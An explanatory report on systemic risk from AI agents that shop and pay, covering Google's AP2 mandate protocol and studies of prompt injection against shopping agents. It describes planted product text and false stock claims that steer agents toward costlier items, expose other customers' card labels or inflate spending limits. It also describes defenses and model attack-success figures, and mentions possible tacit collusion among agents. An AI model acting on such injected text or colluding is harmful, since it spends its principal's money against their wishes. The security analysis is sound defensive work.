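# How AI Agents That Pay, Buy and Contract Change an Economy's Exposure to Attack

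## What agents do in the economy and what makes a failure systemic

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or making a payment, to reach a goal someone has set. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with tools that let them browse websites, fill in forms and call other software. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all had agents or services that shop for people, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had built ways for such agents to pay. Firms are trying out agents that manage cash and route payments across borders. Economists and regulators have begun to ask how this affects the safety of payments, and in particular whether an economy is easier to bring down when software does the buying and paying instead of people.

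*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, uses the purchase of a new book to show what agents change. A person buying it without an agent hears that the book is out, looks at a few shops, picks one that seems genuine and cheap enough, types in a card number and presses the button. A person with an agent gives one standing instruction to buy the latest book on the subject when it appears, wherever the price is best, and software then makes most of the remaining choices.

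| Decision | Person at a web shop | Agent with a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What to want | The person | The person, through the wording of the instruction |
| When to buy | The person | The agent, which watches for publication |
| Which book fits | The person | The agent |
| Which shops to consider | The person, helped by a search engine | The agent |
| Whether the seller is genuine | The person | The agent, from what it reads |
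| Which card or account pays | The person | The agent, within the permission it has |
| Whether to go ahead | The person | The person if the product asks for a final click, otherwise the agent |

Davidovic and Tourpe call this a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The last row is still unsettled. In April 2026 they wrote that people typically review and finalize the purchase. But a final click protects less than it appears to if the person has stopped reading what they approve. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that staff who receive an AI system's recommendations may drift into rubber-stamping them, and there is little reason to expect more care from someone making a routine purchase.

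The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Reed and colleagues say that the principal has "goal autonomy", meaning it sets the aim, while the agent has "solution autonomy", meaning it chooses the means and changes them as new information comes in. The agent may even recruit other AI systems as assistants. Even an instruction that sounds narrow can leave the agent a good deal to decide. An instruction to buy "at the best price", for example, does not settle whether an unknown shop is acceptable, so the agent has to decide. Its tolerance for risk may be quite different from its principal's, and Reed and colleagues point out that such a difference is hard for the user to detect or correct.

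An agent also gives a thief more places to attack. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or take something out. For the person buying a book, these include the web page, the email account and the card. The agent adds every review and product description it reads, the tools it calls, the stored record of what it may buy, and the servers of the company that runs it. In *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Shaffer gives the example of criminals who break in and change the agent's objectives or its payment details. An agent may also remove a few points of attack, since a buyer who never visits a fake shop cannot type a password into it, but the attack surface almost certainly grows overall.

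### Why a larger attack surface is not yet fragility

A systemic failure stops a service that others depend on, as opposed to causing many private losses that add up. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that the term comes from finance, where it meant the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. The term describes how far the consequences reach, so even a very improbable event can be systemic.

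Suppose a million households each have a shopping agent with $100 to spend, and each agent has a one in a thousand chance of falling for a fraud in any month. If the frauds are independent of each other, about 1,000 households lose their money each month, $100,000 in all. The standard deviation of the monthly count is √(np(1 − p)), which is about 32 for n = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, so nearly every month has between 900 and 1,100 victims. A card company can cover those losses out of its fees. If a larger attack surface doubles each agent's risk, the losses double. The households and the card company are worse off, but every shop stays open and everybody else's payments go through.

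If all million agents share one flaw, there might be a one in a thousand chance each month that somebody exploits it and they all fail; otherwise none do. The expected number of victims is still 1,000 a month, but on average 83 years pass with no losses before a month in which every household loses its money, $100 million in total. Real cases lie between fully independent failures and fully shared ones. If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of monthly victims becomes np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], and a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,160.

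So neither the number of entry points nor the average loss shows whether an arrangement is fragile. If every household switched to a single, very well defended agent, there would be fewer entry points and the average loss would fall, but losses in the worst month would rise.

### Four conditions for a systemic failure

Even the month in which a million agents fail is only a large fraud. An economy can absorb $100 million spread over a million households. For many small compromises to stop a service that others rely on, four things have to come together:

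1. The agents share a weakness, so that an attack that works on one works on many. The common element might be a model, a piece of payment software or a source of data.
2. The failure spreads faster than people can respond. If a bank notices trouble at noon and can halt payments by one o'clock, what matters is how many agents have paid by one.
3. Nobody can reverse the payments. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge weeks later. Other transfers reach settlement finality, the point after which the system that carried a payment can no longer undo it, within seconds.
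4. Other parties depend on the service. A household without its book is merely annoyed. A wholesaler whose customers' payments all fail on the same morning may be unable to pay its own suppliers, and so on up the chain.

Removing any one of these conditions keeps the damage smaller. Without a common weakness, the attacker has to start again with each victim. If people can step in quickly enough, they contain the loss, and if the bank can recover the money, only administrative work remains. If nobody depends on the service, the failure doesn't spread. These conditions are matters of degree, and a great deal of one can make up for a shortage of another. A systemic failure can also happen in other ways. If a company that runs most of the agents in some trade suffered an outage, buying would stop even though no money had been stolen, and whether payments are reversible would hardly matter.

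Most of these ingredients appear in the IMF note. Davidovic and Tourpe list correlated behavior among agents built on similar models, payment at machine speed, and a wider attack surface as separate risks. The main danger, in their view, is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. They also expect risk to shift from the correctness of single transactions to the behavior of the whole system. That seems right, but a list of separate risks does not establish it. Arguing that the system is fragile requires showing that several of these risks are present in the same place at the same time, which is harder to support.

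### Setting aside the coordination advantage

Many other worries about large numbers of AI systems stem from a possible coordination advantage, meaning that the systems may cooperate with each other better than people can. Copies of one model might work together because each can predict what the others will do. Agents might make secret agreements in messages that people don't read or wouldn't recognize as messages. Selling agents might keep prices high without any agreement, because each has learned that undercutting the others starts a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Darius and colleagues describe scenarios of tacit collusion and emergent communication in an imagined electricity grid run by AI agents. The scenarios show how such behavior could arise, not how often it does.

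There are two reasons to study fragility without assuming that agents are especially good at cooperating. First, if agents make economies more fragile even without that ability, the conclusion holds whether or not they turn out to have it. Second, the remedies differ. A regulator worried about collusion will want to monitor what agents say to each other, but that does nothing about a bug they all share.

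The remaining case is correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time for the same reason without communicating. Two agents that read the same doctored review may both buy the same worthless product, even though neither has any information about the other. Similarly, burglars who learn to pick one brand of lock can use that skill on every house that has it.

One way to tell collusion from correlated failure is to imagine cutting every agent off from the others. Collusion would end, because it requires each agent to adjust to what the others do, but a correlated failure would continue unchanged. Darius and colleagues study only risks that emerge from interaction between agents, so their study would exclude a thousand agents that are fooled by the same page but never interact, even though those agents could empty a thousand accounts.

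Herding is harder to classify because agents affect each other without cooperating. For example, one agent's selling may lower a price, which prompts another agent to sell. Darius and colleagues treat herding and tacit collusion as different patterns, and herding belongs with the mechanisms that need no coordination advantage. These mechanisms can still involve contact between agents, as when one agent passes a malicious message to another in the ordinary course of business.

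### The comparison with people

People already lose money to fraud, so a loss rate for agents means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same transactions made by people using existing automated systems. Some of those systems are decades old. Davidovic and Tourpe trace them to American Express software that automated parts of credit authorization in the 1980s, and to neural networks that scored card payments for fraud in the 1990s. With these systems, a person still started the payment. When an agent starts it instead, much of the existing automation stays in place.

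People, the baseline for this comparison, also make mistakes, such as falling for fake shops and paying the same invoice twice. If a trick fooled people in two purchases out of a thousand and agents in one, handing the purchases to agents would halve the losses from that trick. Anyone who still thought the economy had become more fragile would have to show that agents' mistakes cluster more than people's, which sometimes cluster too. Comparing the same set of transactions also excludes the effect of a change in how much people buy. Agents make buying easier, so people may buy more, and total fraud could rise even if fraud per purchase fell.

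### How much agents buy

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count across the merchants it serves, distinguishes three quantities that headlines about AI shopping mix up. AI-referred traffic consists of shoppers who click through to a store from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders, the only ones in which software commits the money, are those the agent itself handled from finding the product to paying for it.

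The first two quantities are large or growing fast. On Cyber Monday 2026, the Monday after Thanksgiving, traffic from AI services to US retail sites was 91% higher than a year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, up from 17% more often in 2025. Adobe counts people clicking on links, and it reports the growth in AI traffic but not its share of all traffic. One in five shoppers began their shopping that week with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026).

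Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, or 0.016%, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a figure from the payment processor Stripe, first reported by the New York Times, of $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days of 2025, though the two amounts come from different years. Larger agent orders probably explain part of the gap between the two percentages, since Forter finds that the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases.

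Forter also reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Their shares are still tiny because they placed almost no orders in 2025. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology", and the market is changing quickly. Meta introduced its agent Muse in September 2026, and by the last week of November Muse accounted for 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network. Muse shops by operating a store's own web pages as a person would. The share of agent orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in early September, when the rest used protocols built for agents, to 80% by late November.

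Retailers disagree about whether to allow Meta's AI agent Muse on their sites. Amazon blocked it over security and privacy concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026). But Walmart let its customers use it to find Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

These counts come from companies that see their own customers and mostly have something to sell. Central bankers have so far offered more description than data. Shaffer's post explains how an agent might choose between payment systems but gives no adoption figures, while Davidovic and Tourpe call adoption "early and still limited". The retail figures also leave out agents that buy for firms, payments between programs over the x402 protocol, and the use of AI inside financial firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial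 Conduct Authority survey separately. Still, the consumer shopping figures are low enough that most shops would not notice if every shopping agent stopped working for a day. Consumer shopping therefore does not yet meet the condition that others depend on the service.

Stated intentions and forecasts are much higher than this. Before Black Friday, 59% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, according to a National Retail Federation figure in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. The software company Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's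 *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That forecast does not include an estimate of the orders agents would place.

Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing company Accenture Song, makes the boldest prediction about agents' own purchases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports Oteh's view that agents made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could reach 10% next year. Starting from one order in 6,150, reaching 10% would take a roughly 600-fold rise in twelve months. Forter's merchants have just seen a 197-fold rise, but it started from almost nothing, and another rise of that size would have to come from people most of whom do not yet trust an agent with their money.

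## How a signed mandate lets an agent pay

When someone buys shoes from a website, the shop and the bank treat the click on the buy button as the buyer's approval. The bank may also ask for a code or a fingerprint, but it assumes that the person it asks is the one buying. That assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists questions that existing payment systems then leave open: whether the user authorized the agent to make this particular purchase, whether the agent's request matches what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the purchase is wrong.

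The crudest way around the problem is to give the agent a card number. The shop then sees an ordinary purchase, and the agent can spend up to the card's limit anywhere that accepts the card. Newer schemes give the agent less authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, limits that authority with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy or pay. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google said the donation would keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

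AP2 relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given document, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one character produces a different code.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2 divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

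- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the cart and the price, and fulfills the order.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a purchase.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the shop.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent proposes.

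One company can play several or all of these roles. A language model may handle any role except the trusted surface, which must be ordinary software. The checks must also run in ordinary code, even where a model handles the communication. These rules guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent.

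There are two mandates because the merchant and the payment companies need to check different things. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers the goods. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and it covers the payee, the amount and the payment method. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one specific cart. Some accounts still use the names from version 0.1, "intent mandate" for the record of the request and "cart mandate" for the record of the approved cart.

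A hash links the two closed mandates. Before payment, the merchant signs a record of the cart, with its items, prices and terms, and both mandates contain a hash of that record. A thief who steals the Payment Mandate for a $110 pair of shoes cannot use it for a different cart, because the hashes will not match. They will also not match if the merchant raises the price by a cent after the approval. In a dispute, an investigator can use the shared hash to match the two mandates, even though the credential provider never had to see the cart's contents.

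### Approval at the checkout and approval in advance

In the simpler flow, the user is present when the agent pays. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2, set it out in nine steps, which reduce to these:

1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
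3. The agent drafts the closed Checkout and Payment Mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The user reads them there and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, which produces the signatures.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is good only for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the payment belongs to that cart.
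7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

This differs little from ordinary online shopping, and the AP2 documentation acknowledges that a normal checkout page can often replace it. The agent has chosen the goods, but the person still sees the final cart and price.

Version 0.2 added a flow in which the user approves first and the agent shops later. The user signs open mandates, which set limits on the purchase, on the trusted surface and then leaves. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent could not use them. Once the agent has a cart that it judges to be within the limits, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own secret key. The merchant and the credential provider then receive a chain containing the user's signature on the limits and the agent's signature on the cart, and check that the cart fits the limits. If a merchant cannot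 tell whether it does, it can refuse and call the user back to approve the purchase.

### Running shoes under $120 this week

Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy "running shoes under $120 this week". The agent has to repeat back what it understands, and the runner has to approve that. Much of the work lies in turning the sentence into limits that a shop's software can check. Under AP2, the standard limit on goods is a list of product identifiers. "Running shoes" is not a product identifier, so the agent must do some shopping before the runner signs anything. Say it finds four suitable models in the right size at three shops. The open mandates could then contain these limits:

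- one pair, from the four listed models
- a purchase from one of the three listed shops
- a payment of at most 11,999 cents
- an expiry date seven days away.

The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, and its sample mandates last one hour. A week is much longer, but the runner asked for it. The spending limit applies to the whole payment, so a payment for a $115 pair with $8 shipping would fail even if the runner had only the price of the shoes in mind.

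On Wednesday one of the shops cuts the price of a listed pair to $110, including shipping. The agent fills the cart, the shop signs it, and the agent signs both closed mandates.

| Party | What it can check | What it cannot tell from its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The limits name this shop and this pair; the cart holds one pair and nothing else; the signing key is the one named in the limits; the hash matches the cart | Whether the runner would have picked this pair |
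| Credential provider | The shop is an allowed payee; $110 is within the limit; the mandate has not expired; the signing key is the right one | What is in the cart |
| Payment processor | The token, the Payment Mandate and the cart's hash belong together | Whether the goods suit the runner |
| Runner | The limits, before leaving; the order, afterwards | Which cart the agent will choose |

Every item in the cart must match an entry in the list, and every entry must have a matching item. If the agent added socks, the merchant's software would have to reject the cart. The check also fails if the software does not recognize a limit.

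However, a signature does not enforce the limit of one pair, because the agent could still sign for another pair at a second shop an hour later. AP2 requires the agent's own software to wait for a receipt showing that the first attempt failed before it signs again. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the rules do not require them to.

The specification is also still inconsistent in places. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and one sample mandate writes $200 as 20000, but another sample has "100.50". If a developer's software read the runner's limit of 11,999 as dollars, it would allow a payment of up to a hundred times what the runner approved.

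### Card tokens and registered agents

The card schemes put more of the control into the payment token. According to *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe, gives the agent a card credential with a restricted scope. The paper explains that the issuer checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry before any money moves. Anyone who copied the runner's token would therefore have trouble spending it at another shop. Stablecoin payments over the x402 protocol have no card issuer to make this check.

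Card networks also identify agents, because limiting the token does not show the shop who is using it. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop can check the signature against a registered key. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can pay with its tokens. AP2 leaves identification to the shopping protocol used with it, on the theory that the mandate should constrain an agent whether or not anyone trusts that agent.

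Mastercard has also published an open standard for verifying agent transactions. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains that tapping a card makes the buyer's intent clear, but the intent is less clear when an agent acts on instructions that are hours or days old.

Instructions that cover several purchases are harder still. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three purchases of $70 each, a fourth of $100 would break the limit, even though the card credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Somebody has to keep a running total, and EMVCo, which manages the EMV specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared record for this purpose. Payment companies could use it to register and look up what a consumer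 has authorized. EMVCo (2026) asked for comments on the draft framework by September 30. It may also develop a way to identify agents and a marker for payments that involve one, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A shared record would make budgets easier to enforce, but it would also be one more service that many payments depend on at once.

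### How much of this is in use

AP2's specification seems to be further along than its deployment. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment to test in 2026, so they built their own. Google's sample agents simulate the payment companies. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping protocol that Google pairs with AP2, mandates are an optional extension that is active only when both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support. Most agent orders on Forter's network in late November went through shops' own web pages, and an ordinary checkout page has no place to put a mandate.

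The card networks have AI partners in operation but handle few agent payments. Visa has nearly 50 such partners and expects to double that number within months (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). But its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that the business would remain "very small" through Visa's 2027 financial year. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest year and did not disclose how many came from agents. In November it announced plans to extend Agentic Ready, its European preparation program, to merchants and payment providers (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026, *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister*).

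Mastercard has cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. That share of purchases is about 25 times the share in retail counts from Black Friday. The estimate also implies that the average agent purchase is half the size of the average online purchase, whereas Forter found that agent orders were larger than direct ones. The estimate probably counts purchases as mediated by agents even when a person still paid.

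Shops also face several competing standards, and PYMNTS expects no single one to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Compatibility would spare shops some work, and a shop that supported several standards could keep selling if one of them failed. But if all the standards shared a component, a flaw in it would affect more shops.

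### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the runner wanted road shoes but receives trail shoes. The signatures on the mandates are all valid. They prove which keys signed, what text they signed, and that nobody has altered the text since. With the hash, they also prove that the payment was for this cart. The runner therefore cannot plausibly deny approving a list that included the trail shoes, and the shop cannot claim that the agent ordered a different pair.

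The signature may not be the runner's own, because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the runner holds a credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, and approving the purchase on the trusted surface produces a signature with the runner's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains the runner's consent on its own screen and signs on the runner's behalf. The shop then has proof that the company vouched for the runner's consent, which is only as reliable as the company's software and honesty.

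The signatures do not prove that the runner wanted trail shoes. The agent drafted the list, and the runner approved it on a screen, perhaps without looking up each model. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent saw before the user or the agent signed. Even without an attacker, an agent that misunderstands "running shoes" can produce a valid mandate for the wrong pair.

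AP2's designers accept this, and argue that the limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. For a single purchase, this improves on handing over a card number. The runner should lose at most $119.99, and the money can go only to a shop on the list. But the cap applies to each mandate separately, so it does not stop many agents with a shared flaw from losing money in the same week.

In November, Visa (2026) used a benchmark to try to measure how often agents choose badly without any attacker. It gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 AI models from 12 labs. In one task, the model had to buy a TV for a customer who had not said everything that mattered. The models had to find out what the customer needed, and buy nothing if nothing fitted. They failed 42.8% of the runs, and the best performers failed 17.8%. Some of those failures may have ended in the right product, since the test also failed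 models that guessed correctly without asking enough. A model that bought the wrong TV could still have produced a valid signature for the purchase.

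## Deceiving an agent before it signs

An agent can waste its principal's money by accidentally buying the wrong TV, but a seller or a thief may also be able to choose which mistake the agent makes, usually through prompt injection. The attacker needs only a place to plant instructions where the agent will read them, not the principal's password or the agent's signing key.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the person using the agent types the malicious instruction. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in outside material, such as a document or a message from another agent. Indirect injection is the greater concern in shopping. Someone buying running shoes has no reason to attack their own agent, but shops have a strong reason to influence it, and they write much of what it reads.

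### Why models mix up instructions and data

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When someone types a name into a web form, a properly written program stores it as a name, even if it looks like a database command. A language model instead receives its developer's rules, the user's request and whatever its tools have fetched as one sequence of text, and it computes a continuation from all of it. Nothing in that calculation guarantees that a shop's product page will influence the output less than the user's request does.

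Developers have tried to add a division between instructions and outside text. Some put special markers around outside text, and others train the model on examples of ignoring any commands in it. Both methods help, but they produce a learned tendency rather than a rule that software enforces, so unfamiliar wording may get around it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

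Even a perfect division between commands and data would not protect a shopping agent from false information. The agent has to use what sellers write, because that is where it finds the price, the sizes and the stock. If a shop falsely claims that the maker has discontinued a cheaper shoe, the agent can be deceived even though the claim contains no command for a filter to remove.

### From a product page to a valid signature

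Harmful text can reach a shopping agent by several routes. Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browsing agent loads could carry malicious instructions. They could also arrive in the result of a tool, such as a price quote, or in a message from a merchant's agent. What follows is much the same in each case. Take a runner whose mandates allow four models of shoe from three shops, at under $120:

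1. One of the shops sells two of the listed models, at $85 and $115. It adds a false statement to its page, to the effect that the $115 model has replaced the $85 one.
2. The agent reads the page while comparing shoes and picks the $115 pair.
3. The shop signs a cart containing that pair, and the agent signs the closed mandates.
4. The merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor check the signatures, the price, the payee and the hash. Everything matches.

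The runner overpaid by $30, and the record of the purchase contains no error. The mandates capped the loss, but they would have protected the runner less if the agent had read the shop's text earlier, while it was drafting the limits.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrate the earlier attack using the purchase of a camera. A user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for at most $50. One of the smaller agents that make up the shopping agent compares the draft limits with the user's request and is meant to flag any difference, but a software update has loosened this checking agent's instructions so that it accepts differences that seem justified. The merchant then claims in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and its quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The shopping agent drafts limits to match. The approval screen describes the $80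 limit as headroom, and the user, who has seen no warning, approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

This attack works only if all three parts succeed, and an attentive user could stop it because the approval screen shows the real limit. Aviv and colleagues propose fairly simple remedies. Merchant text may report a fee, but the agent should never treat that text as a reason to raise a limit, and the approval screen should block any limit above the one the user gave.

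### Ten runs with basketball shoes

Debi and colleagues published the first of these attacks on AP2 in January 2026. They built a working shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it each time to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten runs without an attack, the agent ranked sensible products first. They then hid instructions in one product's description to make the agent favor it, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs with the attack. In six of those runs, the ranking plainly contradicted what the user wanted, for instance the brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the hidden text is harder to judge.

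Their other attack was a direct injection, in which a malicious user tried to persuade the agent to fetch other customers' data. The agent did so in two of ten runs and made a partial attempt in three more.

Ten runs of one task on one model can show that an attack is possible, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would work. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and from about 6% to 51% for the data attack. The researchers measured which product came first but not which one a user went on to buy.

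### False claims work better than commands

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) followed this up with a much larger test in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran Google's published sample code for AP2 version 0.2 unchanged and assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant, so all their attacks came from product text.

| What the product text contained | What counted as success | Model | Successes |
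|---|---|---|---|
| A command to look up another customer's payment method | The wallet released that customer's card label to the agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| A command to change the cart | The signed cart had an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| A false claim about stock or a product's successor | The agent recommended the more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

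The first row is less serious than it sounds, because the customers were fictional and a card label is something like "Mastercard ending in 4242", which a thief cannot spend. Google accepted the lookup problem as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The rows also come from two different models, and the false claims deceived the older one only 23.3% of the time.

Louck and colleagues tried three rounds of wording, keeping the model and the scoring the same. The two attacks worked 32% and 14% of the time in the first round, and 90% and 56% in the last. A real attacker would presumably refine the wording too, so I would not call the final figures unfair, but they describe a determined attacker rather than the average dishonest shop.

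Stronger models were not reliably harder to fool. False claims worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, with one of the expensive Pro models at 67.1%. They worked 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 instead declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper one was in stock, or suggested a third option. A model can therefore treat a seller's claim as something to verify, although most of those tested did not.

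Recent Opus models obeyed a command to promote a product in 3.3% to 4.4% of scenarios, while xAI's Grok models obeyed in more than half. When Louck and colleagues rewrote the command as a factual claim, it succeeded in 71.8% of trials across 27 models from six organizations. The two sets of scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that training models to resist injected commands does little to help them resist lies.

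They also tested Google's own consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when it fetched the claim from a web page. It never changed its recommendation when the page didn't contain the claim. The filter seems to cover what the user types but not what the assistant reads, even though a shopping assistant needs protection from web pages more than from its user. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

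### A defense that checks the cart

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which mostly ignores what the product text means. It has three parts:

- The agent can no longer name the customer whose payment methods it wants. The wallet works that out from the login, so a command to look up somebody else has nothing to act on.
- The software records each product and price when the shop displays it. It rejects a cart with an undisplayed item, a changed price, a total that does not add up, or a payee other than the shop that showed the product.
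- If the user set no budget and the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, the software asks the user to confirm.

The first two parts stopped the attacks that rely on commands and blocked no honest purchases in the tests. They rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from false claims, because each cart held a real product at its displayed price. The third part flagged all 68, but it also interrupted all 16 honest requests in which the user wanted the better product and had not given a budget.

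The confirmation never appears when the attacker's product is the cheapest, so a shop selling a worthless shoe for $40 would not trigger it. No check on the cart can establish whether the shoe is any good.

AP2 already includes some of this protection, if developers use it. In tests by Louck and colleagues, AP2's list of allowed payees rejected all 634 attacks that redirected the money, and a tight price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty, so a developer who copies it gets the signatures without the limits.

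### Forty-eight threats, eight of them high

Prompt injection is only one of the 48 threats to AP2 that Aviv and colleagues cataloged in August 2026. Ten involve manipulating what a mandate means, and these include most of the attacks above. The other 38 concern stolen or confused signing authority, tampered software, payments no longer tied to the conditions the user approved, and records with too little detail to settle a dispute.

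Eight of the 48 reached the "high" band in at least one way of deploying AP2. In one of them, shopping agents, merchants and the credential provider share a tool server, and a dishonest merchant registers a quoting tool there under a name close to the official one. Some agents call it by mistake. Nobody notices because the prices it returns are correct, but each call gives the merchant details of a live transaction, which it can use to make requests that only another party should be able to make.

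The ratings rank threats by judgment and don't measure how often they occur. Each rating averages a standard software-severity score with the sum of ten factors for agent-specific risk, then multiplies by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen the attacks in production. Poisoning what an agent reads before it signs scores 8.3 on the first and 6.5 on the second, which gives a rating of 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for high. If a rater lowered one of the ten factors by half a point, the rating would fall to 6.9, which is medium. Aviv and colleagues carried out attacks covering all eight threats on their own testbed, which shows that the attacks can work but not that any company's deployment is vulnerable to them.

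### What a 2% success rate means

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update from OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's figures come from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions to find attacks on leading models. The scenarios include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from an earlier competition.

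| Model | Test | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted setting | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |
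| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

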